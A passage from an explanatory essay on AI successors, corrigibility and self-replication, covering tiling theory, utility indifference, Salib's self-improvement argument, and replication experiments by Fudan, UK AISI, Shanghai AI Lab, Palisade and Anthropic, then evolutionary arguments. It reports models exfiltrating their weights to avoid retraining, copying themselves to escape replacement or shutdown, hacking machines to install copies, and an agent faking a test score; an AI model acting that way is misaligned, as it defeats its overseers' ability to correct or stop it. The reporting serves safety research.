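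Engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, and Löb's theorem doesn't stop A from building a simple successor whose behaviour it can check directly. The difficulty comes when B's safety depends on whether its open-ended reasoning is correct. A more capable successor is likely to depend on such reasoning, since better reasoning is the point of building it.

### Probability instead of proof

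People trust doctors and pilots without proof that they will always be right, so an agent might also settle for a high probability that its successor will be right. Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators*, an announcement of a research project on tiling, that the first difficulty was that probability theory had no good tools for agents that reason about themselves.

Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benya Fallenstein proposed a hypothetical device, called a reflective oracle, that lets a program predict the output of any program, including itself. Researchers used it to adapt AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment but can't normally represent itself, because it isn't computable. The adapted version can include agents like itself among its hypotheses.

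However, an agent with such a device can see what its successor will do, so it never has to trust something it can't predict. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a related limitation, which is that the adapted AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and it isn't clear how it would treat self-improvement. Faster hardware, for example, would be no use to it.

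Logical induction, developed mainly by Garrabrant, is more realistic. It gives probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For instance, before calculating a distant digit of π, it might give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. The method works like a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Over time, a reasoner that uses this method learns to trust its later self. If it found out that its later self would consider a statement at least 90% likely, it would now consider the statement about 90% likely or more. It never claims that its later self is always right, the kind of claim that Löb's theorem makes problematic.

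Demski reports that this approach has produced a limited tiling result. In what appears to be his reply to a reader of the announcement, he writes that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He expects probabilistic results to be strong enough, and he would rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties than prove that every action is safe. This seems right for any agent that works in a hospital, where even a careful action occasionally goes wrong.

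### When an agent has no reason to change itself

Researchers also use tiling to test decision theories, the rules by which agents choose. In one example, an agent is stranded in a desert, and a driver who can read its code will take it to town only if it will pay £100 on arrival. If the agent considers only the future consequences of each action, it won't pay, because paying gains it nothing once it is in town. The driver sees this in the code and leaves the agent behind. If the agent had known about the driver beforehand, it would have rewritten itself to pay in such cases. Its decision theory doesn't tile, because the agent would replace it if it could.

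Updateless decision theory avoids this by having the agent pick the best overall plan for every situation it might face, then follow the plan. An agent of this kind pays the driver without needing to rewrite itself. In 2024, Demski drafted a paper called *Understanding Trust*, and *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) names Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport as his co-authors. Its main theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself:

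E(u | m) ≤ max E(u | a)

Here u is how well things turn out by the agent's own standards, E is the expected value, m is any action that modifies the agent, and a ranges over the actions that don't. The idea is that modifying yourself only fixes in advance what you will do later, which gains nothing if you would make the best choice then anyway.

The theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of what it knows. No real agent comes close to this. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a draft, proposes replacing the assumption with gradual learning. The agent may sometimes overestimate the benefit of changing itself, but the draft argues that the average overestimate shrinks towards zero. This holds only under further conditions, such as the agent's choices in different situations being independent. The draft is unsigned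 and shows no sign of review, so it is better treated as a suggestion than as an established result.

Demski describes tiling results in general as very theoretical and far from giving practical advice that isn't already obvious. When he wrote the announcement, he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still studying the problem. According to MATS's profile *Abram Demski*, he has also started guessing what the eventual advice might be, so that researchers can try it on systems like today's.

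Even a perfect version of the theorem would leave a safety gap, because an agent that does not strictly prefer to change itself may still be indifferent to a change. If a safety limit makes no difference to how well the agent expects to do by its own standards, the theorem gives it no reason to keep the limit in its successor.

### Passing on corrigibility

The goals that an agent preserves may also be wrong, so people need to be able to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) defines a "corrigible" AI system as one that cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, for example by shutting it down. Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, and it should have no incentive to cause or prevent the press. It should also keep this behaviour when it modifies itself and pass it on to any new subsystems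 it creates. The researchers examined several proposals but couldn't show that any met all these requirements.

A proposal known as utility indifference shows why the last requirement is difficult. Suppose the research agent values a normal day's work at 10 points and being shut down at 0. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. To remove this reason, its designers give it a bonus whenever somebody presses the button, and they set the bonus so that, for every action a,

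value of a if pressed = value of a if not pressed

The agent receives a bonus that makes up for whatever it would lose by being shut down, so it no longer has a reason to resist shutdown. But it now compares actions only by how well they turn out when nobody presses the shutdown button. Suppose it can build a successor without a button, worth 10 points, or one with a button, worth 9.9 because the button takes some effort to build. The button matters only if somebody presses it, and the bonus cancels any difference in that case. The agent therefore leaves the button out.

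*Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines corrigible agents as those with no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. An agent could satisfy that definition and still build a successor that doesn't.

Ordinary rules can have the same gap. "Never email a patient's record" limits only what the research agent itself does, so if its successor emails a record, the research agent hasn't broken the rule as written. Its designers could instead tell it to make sure that no record ever leaves the university. This covers successors but also staff, and an agent that took it literally might block doctors' emails.

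A better rule is that the agent may create only systems that follow all of its limits, including this rule. If the rule didn't include itself, the agent would have to give its successor the ban on emailing records, but the successor could build a third system without the ban. The rule would stop working after one generation, just as von Neumann's self-reproducing machine would stop reproducing after one generation without the part that copies its instructions.

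A rule that covers successors works only if the agent can follow it. Outside software can ensure that a child never has more permissions than its parent, but there is no equivalent check for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, because it comes largely from the successor's weights and instructions. The research agent may try to train a corrigible model and fail. Subliminal learning can pass on the parent's traits through training data, but it is unreliable and also transmits unwanted ones. People therefore need to test each generation for corrigibility themselves instead of assuming that a corrigible parent will produce a corrigible successor.

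A stronger kind of corrigibility might help. LessWrong's wiki entry, also called *Corrigibility*, describes an AI that would rebuild its shutdown button if something destroyed it, and would prefer to avoid changes to itself that could make it incorrigible. Such an agent would have a reason to put the button in its successor. But the entry leaves this stronger kind out of its basic definition, because people may not want an AI that actively helps with its own shutdown. An agent that takes the initiative in correcting itself could, for example, act on a mistaken idea of what its operators want.

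### Whether an AI would want a successor

An AI that doesn't share its makers' goals faces the same risk with any successor it builds. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2023) describes the usual argument that greater ability helps with almost any goal, so an AI that could improve itself would do so repeatedly until nobody could control it. Salib, a law professor, replies that this ignores the AI's own alignment problem. If people can't reliably give a more capable system the goals they want, an AI may not be able to either, and a successor with different goals could endanger the AI's plans.

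In a later comment, Salib argues that it makes little difference whether the AI builds a separate successor or rewrites itself, because in both cases the result may have different goals and would then want to keep them. Salib doubts that the AI could stop just before its goals changed unless it understood its own workings well enough to monitor them closely.

The AI's choice can be written as a bet. Suppose it expects a value of V, by its own standards, if it carries on without a successor. A successor that shares its goals would bring a higher value, W, and one that doesn't would bring a lower value, L. If the chance of shared goals is p, building is worthwhile when

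pW + (1 − p)L > V

which is the same as

p > (V − L) / (W − L)

An AI that expects to achieve little on its own has a much weaker reason to hold back from building a successor. Suppose the outcome is worth 100 to the AI if the successor shares its goals (W) and 0 if it doesn't (L). If the AI expects to achieve 80 on its own, which is the case Salib considers, it should build only if it is more than 80% sure that the successor shares its goals. If it expects to achieve only 10, perhaps because its developers plan to replace it next month, it needs to be only more than 10% sure.

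Salib's conclusion also depends on timing. In an interview on the Lawfare podcast, he said the danger is lower if AI systems can understand the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves. Otherwise, an AI could build a successor before it noticed the risk.

Some improvements avoid the problem. An AI that starts an exact copy of itself, or runs on faster chips, keeps the same weights and has little reason to expect different goals. Copies can still diverge, and a goal such as "I should keep running" could set two copies against each other. But a thousand loyal copies could do a great deal even if none were more capable than the original. Salib's argument is strongest when a successor needs new weights. Rewriting the scaffold is an intermediate case, since the model stays the same but its instructions may change.

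Competition can also make building a successor more attractive. If a rival is about to build a more powerful system, an AI that waits may lose everything it was trying to protect. In the formula, the rival lowers V and therefore the confidence the AI needs. Two AI systems might both prefer that neither builds a successor, yet both build one because neither can trust the other to wait. Developers face the same pressure, and at present they decide whether to train the next model. An AI that opposed the decision would have to refuse, do the work badly, or try to influence the successor's goals, and each of these is a safety problem.

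An AI can achieve some goals even if its successor doesn't share them. An AI that only wants to finish today's review has no reason to care what its successor values next year. An AI that wants somebody to prove a famous conjecture might be content with any successor that is good at mathematics. An AI may also not mind if its goals change. Salib's argument applies to systems with lasting goals that a successor could frustrate, and it is uncertain how many AI systems will have such goals.

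Finally, an AI might solve its own alignment problem. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AIs might learn to edit their own weights or design a successor that is much easier to understand. It concludes that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like. An AI that solved its alignment problem would lose its reason for restraint, even though people might still be unable to align it.

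Salib gives a good reason to doubt that every capable AI will rush to improve itself, but not a reason to rely on AI systems' restraint. An AI that declined to build a successor could still do serious harm with the abilities it already had.

### Services instead of a lasting agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI needs a single agent with lasting goals. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many specialised systems each do a limited job, such as translating a text or designing a part. Existing services could also develop new ones, with one collecting training data, another training the model and a third testing it. AI could then speed up its own development without any one system improving itself.

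In PostTrainBench, the job of agents such as Claude more or less ended once they had trained a model such as Gemma. Claude didn't need Gemma to share its goals or carry on its work. Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because Claude doesn't have to prove that everything Gemma does later will be safe. Salib's problem doesn't arise either if Claude has no plans that Gemma could upset.

Drexler argues that people can get most of what they want from advanced AI without building agents with long-term goals, though he doesn't claim that nobody will build them. The main objection is economic, since a company may prefer one agent that runs a project for six months to fifty services that its staff have to coordinate. The agent remembers what it has done and needs less supervision. Training agents on such long projects could also produce the long-term goals that Drexler hopes to avoid.

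Giving a system a limited job doesn't guarantee safety, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test. Somebody still has to decide whether each new service is good enough to use. If developers leave that decision to another service, perhaps because people can't keep up, they need a reason to trust its judgement of systems that may be more capable than it is.

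## Copying without permission

Only if people control the computers a new AI system runs on can they decide whether it is good enough to use. When the research agent starts a figure-checker, the university and its suppliers provide everything the checker needs, and the university can stop it by ending a program or cancelling a key. An agent that copied itself without permission would have to obtain these resources itself, and nobody would have a simple way to turn the copy off.

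### What an unauthorised copy needs

Such a copy needs four things:

- **Weights.** The agent has to get hold of the weights file. Normally it only sends requests to a server that stores the file.
- **Computing capacity.** The weights have to fit in the memory of a machine that the agent can use, and that machine usually belongs to someone else.
- **A working installation.** The weights do nothing without a program to run them and a scaffold that lets the model act.
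- **A way to keep running.** The copy has to survive restarts, unpaid bills and administrators who notice it.

For a sub-agent, the data centre supplies the first three and the university pays for the fourth. An unauthorised copy would depend much less on other people's cooperation, so it would be closer to reproduction in the strict sense and harder to stop.

The law might still hold whoever was behind the copy responsible. The registration system that Blycha and colleagues propose could make a company liable for anything its agent's unregistered copies do and require registered agents to report any unregistered agents they encounter, though it wouldn't shut the copies down.

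Researchers have been testing parts of this process since at least 2023. The results depend heavily on whether they told the model to copy itself, whether the computers had real defences, and whether the copy had to sustain itself afterwards.

### The early tests

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems had already crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. They gave two openly available models software for operating a computer, then tested whether each could copy itself to avoid a shutdown and whether it could make a copy that would go on to make another. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine of ten, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*.

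As BGR pointed out, the models were following instructions. They already had access to the weights and the machine. The experiment showed that a model could carry out a long installation and fix missing files and software conflicts, but it left out most of the obstacles to unauthorised copying.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute separately tested the abilities a model would need to copy itself without permission. Its RepliBench benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a protected system, installing them elsewhere and keeping them running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of 9.

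These scores give a model ten tries at a task and count a single success as enough. If each try succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

This reaches 50% when q is only about 6.7%, so a model could score 50% on a task while failing about 14 of every 15 tries.

The models could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. UK AISI concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but were improving quickly. It tested only the separate components of self-replication, using simulated versions of services such as payment processors where possible. A model can't replicate itself if it fails an essential component, and it may still fail to combine the components even if it passes each one separately.

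*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence on models available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely replication is.

### A service under threat

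An agent might also copy itself because doing so helps with some other task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes an experiment in which each model was told that it was running as a service on a cluster of computers and had to keep the service available. Meanwhile, an automated process kept shutting down instances of the service. Starting more instances in the same group helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The lasting solution was to set up a separate group that the process didn't touch.

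Of the 21 model variants, 18 started extra instances in at least one run, but only seven found the lasting solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it in 70% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Every rate in the results is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten runs per model, so the true rates could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower.

Many models also made far more instances than they needed. Claude Sonnet 4 made more than three in 90% of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 80%. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already set up a stable replacement but set up another after detecting that the old group was still shrinking.

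Liu and colleagues call the lasting solution an "escape" and describe the shutdowns as a threat to the agent's existence, but a human administrator with the same instructions would probably have done the same. The model had permission to start programs on the cluster, the cluster already stored everything a new instance needed, and the instructions required "appropriate measures" to keep the service available. The test is better evidence that agents can overuse resources than that they want to survive. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

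### Palisade's chain of copies

The Fudan and Shanghai experiments gave the models access to the machines they would use. The research organisation Palisade Research removed that help in May 2026. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer on a test network, copy a model and its software there, and start it. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. (In the names below, "27B" means 27 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.)

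| Model | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |

The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models, whose weights stayed on their makers' servers, installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install another developer's model. The speed of improvement is still striking, and an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered it the new part of the study.

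The copies could also make copies. Air and colleagues started second and third rounds from copies that had succeeded, with a different target each time. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% in the first round to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. With only one attempt per round, the chance of completing all three would be about 0.1%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first prompt.

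A low success rate matters less if copies can keep trying. If each copy makes k attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it leaves kp copies on average. The number of copies tends to grow only if

kp > 1

At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs more than three attempts on average to replicate once, and at 6% it needs about 17. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy that nobody noticed for a day might make enough attempts if it kept finding suitable machines.

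Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle, but they didn't test whether the agent could do it. They told the agent which computer to attack, and they set up that computer with one simple weakness, no further layers of defence, and chips powerful enough to run the model. Few computers on the internet have such chips. The researchers also ended the demonstration after three copies, so no copy had to stay hidden or pay for anything.

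In June, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reported a similar experiment on an isolated network of varied machines. Individual agents often failed, but their copies kept trying until an attack worked. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the success rates at about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying, or 37% overall. He notes that the agents had ready-made tools for the copying step, so a model without them would probably do worse.

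### Copies on household devices

Palisade's copies needed the kind of chips found in data centres, but a small enough model might run on cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this idea at Anthropic. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the necessary steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. One model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

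Anthropic's agents could also leave notes for their successors. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% to 84% over five generations as each read earlier generations' notes. This is Lamarckian inheritance, like the research agent's notes folder. It could help an unauthorised copy adapt to unfamiliar devices without changes to its weights.

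The study has several limits that make it less alarming than its headlines. Anthropic removed some security measures from its tests and didn't demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). The researchers did run a small model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, but critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments don't show self-replication. This objection is serious because somebody can still stop a replicator that depends on an outside model by cutting off its access to that model.

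Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability in these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think such a replicator might take days to double in number. If doubling took three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw signs of "vendor exaggeration" in the post. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said nobody yet knows how likely the scenario is.

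### Ability and inclination

None of the main tests had a model decide to copy itself, overcome real defences and then keep the copy going.

| Test | Did the instructions call for copying? | Were there real defences? | Did the copy have to sustain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | yes | no | no |
| RepliBench | yes, in parts | simple or simulated ones | only in separate tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | no, but they called for keeping a service available | no | no |
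| Air and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Zhou and Freeman | yes | no, a simplified network | no |

Most of these tests measure whether a model can copy itself if it tries, and provide little evidence about whether it would try without instructions. Ability and inclination can change separately. Air and colleagues cite UK AISI figures in which measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, while no model made a spontaneous attempt.

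Models have tried to copy themselves in experiments designed to provoke it. In one experiment that Air and colleagues describe, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that a different model would replace them. Whether a model tries to copy itself therefore seems to depend strongly on the situation, and a test that finds no attempts is evidence only about the situations it included.

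Agents may also become inclined to copy themselves while pursuing ordinary goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test, but they ran their own commands on another company's computers. Air and colleagues argue that training agents for longer projects could encourage self-preservation, because an agent that keeps running is more likely to finish. None of the copying tests confirms this prediction.

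A model does not need an inclination to spread if a person instructs it to. A criminal who wants an AI worm needs only a model with the ability. Refusals help a little, since GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. But Qwen's refusals were inconsistent, and anyone who has an open model's weights can train it not to refuse. For open models, it is therefore more important to measure ability than inclination.

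Two leading developers now give replication less weight in their safety rules, even though AI systems have become better at it. Anthropic used to treat replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but removed it from the relevant thresholds in its 2026 policy. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

### Large closed models and small descendants

To copy itself, an agent running on Claude or GPT would first have to get the model's weights file out of the developer's guarded servers. An open model's weights file is already public, and some agents in Palisade's experiment downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine they were on.

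A model's size is a separate barrier to copying. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter, and Air and colleagues ran them on two chips with 80 GB of memory each. At the same rate, a model with a trillion parameters would take up 1,000 GB and need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one. It is therefore hard to find enough hardware for a very large model, even an open one whose weights are easy to obtain. The weights of a large closed model are also hard to obtain.

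A smaller, specialised descendant could get around both barriers. A closed model could train a small open one, much as Claude trained Gemma in PostTrainBench, or install one that already exists, as Opus 4.6 did for Palisade. Unlike a copy, this successor would lack much of its maker's general ability, and it might not share its maker's goals, which is the problem Salib thinks would make an AI hesitate.

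Small size may not limit a descendant's ability for long. Qwen3.5-35B never completed Palisade's task, but a newer model of the same size succeeded in 13% of runs, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%. Air and colleagues hadn't trained any of these models for the task and think training could plausibly raise their success rates. Specialisation would help least with finding suitable machines and staying on them, which the tests have hardly covered.

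An agent could also copy itself without copying the model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post, points out that about 50 KB of text files define an agent such as OpenClaw. These files are more than two million times smaller than Qwen3.5-122B's weights, so they are easy to copy to another computer. The copy would still need a model to run on. If it used a company's model, the company could stop it by closing the account it used.

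## Whether natural selection could take over from deliberate design

A population of agents can change in ways nobody planned, even if every agent has permission to run. Suppose the university has 100 agents. One has instructions that lead it to create three helpers per round, and the other 99 have instructions that lead them to create two. Each agent stops once it has created its helpers, and every helper inherits its parent's instructions. After twelve rounds, the numbers are:

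Three-helper type: 1 × 3¹² = 531,441
Two-helper type: 99 × 2¹² = 405,504

The three-helper type has grown from 1% of the population to about 57% because it made more agents like itself. Nobody chose it, and it may be no better at reviewing papers.

If parents kept running alongside their helpers, the three-helper type would multiply by 4 each round instead of 3, and the two-helper type by 3 instead of 2, so the three-helper type would reach only about 24%. Even if the university capped the total by shutting down agents at random after each round to get back to 100, the three-helper type would still tend to increase its share, unless the few early agents of that type were among those shut down.

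In practice, helpers like the figure-checker end with their task and leave no descendants. The research agent starts the next review from the same saved instructions, so the number of helpers it created last time has no effect. The habit of creating more helpers can become more common only if something carries it past the end of the task. Suppose every helper saved its instructions to a shared library, and each new agent took its instructions from a random entry. The type that creates three helpers would add more entries each round, so more new agents would start with its instructions. The university could prevent this by letting helpers read the library but not add to it.

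### Copies without errors

Natural selection also needs inherited differences. Copying errors supply these in organisms, which never eliminate such errors completely, but software can. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that a model that copies its own weights file can therefore replicate but can't evolve. Selection wouldn't restore the errors, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful and selection therefore favours accurate copying.

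Hintze built tiny language models that reproduce less exactly. Each model outputs a text, its "genome". A program runs this text as code, which trains a new model to output the same text. As in von Neumann's machine, the genome serves both as instructions and as something to copy. The new model picks each character partly at random, so it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 didn't work, because nearly any random change to a computer program breaks it. Hintze then added comments, notes that the computer ignores, to the genome. A harmless misprint appeared in one of them, and all 20 offspring of that model inherited it. In larger experiments, selection improved the models and adapted them to narrow niches.

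These models had at most about 1.2 million parameters. Hintze also tested whether a real language model with 600 million parameters could teach its offspring. The teaching took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the offspring acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Hintze concludes that large models can't feasibly reproduce this way for now.

Self-replication doesn't guarantee the ability to evolve in simpler programs either. Most computer viruses, for example, spread without evolving. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) searched 3 billion random programs and found 170 that copied themselves. They concluded from this small sample that such programs are probably, but not certainly, able to evolve.

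An agent's notes and instructions can vary much more easily than its weights, as the inherited notes in Zhou and Freeman's tests showed. But agents write such notes because they expect them to help, so the changes are not random in the way that mutations are.

### Growth regret

Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to compare evolution by selection alone with evolution in which individuals also learn or search for improvements. A plant whose seeds suit either wet years or dry years can illustrate the model. In a wet year, every wet-year seed grows into a plant with m seeds, and every dry-year seed dies. In a dry year, the reverse happens.

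Let p be the chance of a wet year and f the fraction of seeds that suit wet years. The plant's descendants multiply by mf in a wet year and by m(1 − f) in a dry one. Because growth multiplies from year to year, the model uses its average logarithm:

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. If 80% of years are wet, the best strategy is for a plant to make 80% of its seeds suit wet years. A plant that made only wet-year seeds would do better in most years, but its line would die out in the first dry one.

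Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently from this its growth regret:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is also the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the environment's probabilities, p and 1 − p, with the lineage's, f and 1 − f. If p is 0.8 and f is 0.5, then

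R = 0.8 ln(1.6) + 0.2 ln(0.4) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

The loss is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A loss of 0.193 nats per generation means that the best lineage typically grows about 21% more each generation. After ten generations, it is typically about seven times the size of a lineage that started out equal to it.

### Selection, learning and search

Now suppose the climate changes. A few plants already have the right mix of seeds for the new climate, and the rest have the old mix. Lo and Zhao compare how quickly growth regret shrinks in the long run under three kinds of evolution:

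- In Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the better lineage outgrows the other. The rate is 2Δ, where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new climate.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap and passes the improvement on. The rate is −2 ln(1 − λ).
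- In agent-directed evolution, the badly adapted lineage first creates n variants of itself. Each closes a random part of the gap, an evaluator picks the best, and that one then learns as before. The rate is −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G, where G depends on how much the best variant achieves on average.

Since G is positive, agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian evolution. Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution if

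λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

If the chance of a wet year rises from 0.5 to 0.8, Δ is 0.193 and learning has to close more than about 17.5% of the gap per generation. Slower learning can hold a population back in the long run because it makes the two lineages more alike, leaving the better one with too little advantage to replace the other.

In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the chance rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour. Learning closes 10% of the gap per generation, and a variant can close up to half of it. Darwinian evolution takes about 145 generations to cut growth regret to 1% of its starting value. Lamarckian evolution takes 22, and agent-directed evolution takes about 6 with one variant per generation and 4 with ten. Most of the Darwinian delay is the time a rare type takes to become common.

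These numbers overstate how well agents that direct their own evolution would do, because the model assumes every variant is an improvement. In AIDE², most of the proposed rewrites weren't good enough to keep. The model also counts generations, not cost, and ten variants usually cost more than one.

The ranking holds only if the evaluator is right. Suppose the chance of a wet year is 0.8 but the evaluator selects whichever variant is closest to 0.7. The lineage then approaches 0.7 as quickly as it would have approached 0.8. It keeps improving by the evaluator's measure but ends up losing about 0.026 nats each generation. Creating more variants only gets it to 0.7 sooner. Lo and Zhao cite a real example of a flawed measure, in which an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that would have shown it was making up its tool use.

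In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the population's mistake, because plants that follow the true chance of 0.8 keep growing faster. But if these plants start as 1% of the population and the others have settled at 0.7, they take about 180 generations to make up half of it. Selection also favours only the behaviour that leaves the most descendants, which for the university's agents could mean creating three helpers when two would be enough.

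### Hendrycks's argument from competition

The dispute about whether AI will evolve to be selfish is mainly about what leaves the most descendants. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies, and between countries, already selects for selfish AI. There are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold.

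Companies and governments that want to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective agents and let them make more and more decisions. Hendrycks expects these agents to be deceptive, to seek power and to have weak moral constraints. Evolution produces altruism mainly towards relatives or individuals who can return a favour. He doubts that kinship or reciprocity would protect people from far more capable AI systems. AI systems can also copy themselves and change much faster than animals, so people might have little time to react.

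The weakest step in Hendrycks's argument is the inference that effective agents will be selfish. A company may well buy an agent that deceives its competitors, but it has good reason to avoid one that deceives the company. His conclusion therefore depends on cases in which selfishness makes an agent more successful and the people choosing between agents don't notice it or don't care.

### Bred like dogs

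The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, which breeding also meets, but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Dog breeders have often selected for obedience and low aggression, and dogs that attack people tend to have fewer puppies.

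Boudry and Friederich draw on Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. One is how accurately individuals copy themselves. Another is whether small inherited changes usually have small effects, so that a population can improve gradually. Hintze's simplest model did badly on this dimension because almost any change was fatal. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

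Populations that score highly on every measure are paradigm cases, and the others are marginal. Boudry and Friederich add that evolution becomes less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct it. The table compares a paradigm case with their description of AI development.

| | Paradigm Darwinian population | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variation | mostly small, undirected changes | often large changes that engineers plan |
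| Sources of inheritance | a few parents | many systems, including competitors' |
| Who selects | nobody | developers, customers and regulators |

They think the most important difference is who does the selecting. Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. A domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. An army could breed AI weapons to be as lethal as possible, just as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness.

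Boudry and Friederich argue that competition doesn't have to reward danger. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses than an aeroplane and its makers don't fully understand how it works. But they point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. The comparison with airlines works best for harms that are visible and easy to trace, like a crash. An agent's habit of hiding its mistakes could take much longer to discover.

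Boudry and Friederich also doubt that natural selection would take over if AI systems began to improve themselves. Such systems would presumably plan their successors, and more intelligent systems would leave less to chance. This argument is good for a single AI that controls its own development, but weaker for many competing systems, because selection can act on planned changes as well as random ones. If some systems plan successors that make many copies of themselves and others plan successors that make few, the first kind will become more common, however carefully each system plans.

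### Breeders and ecosystems

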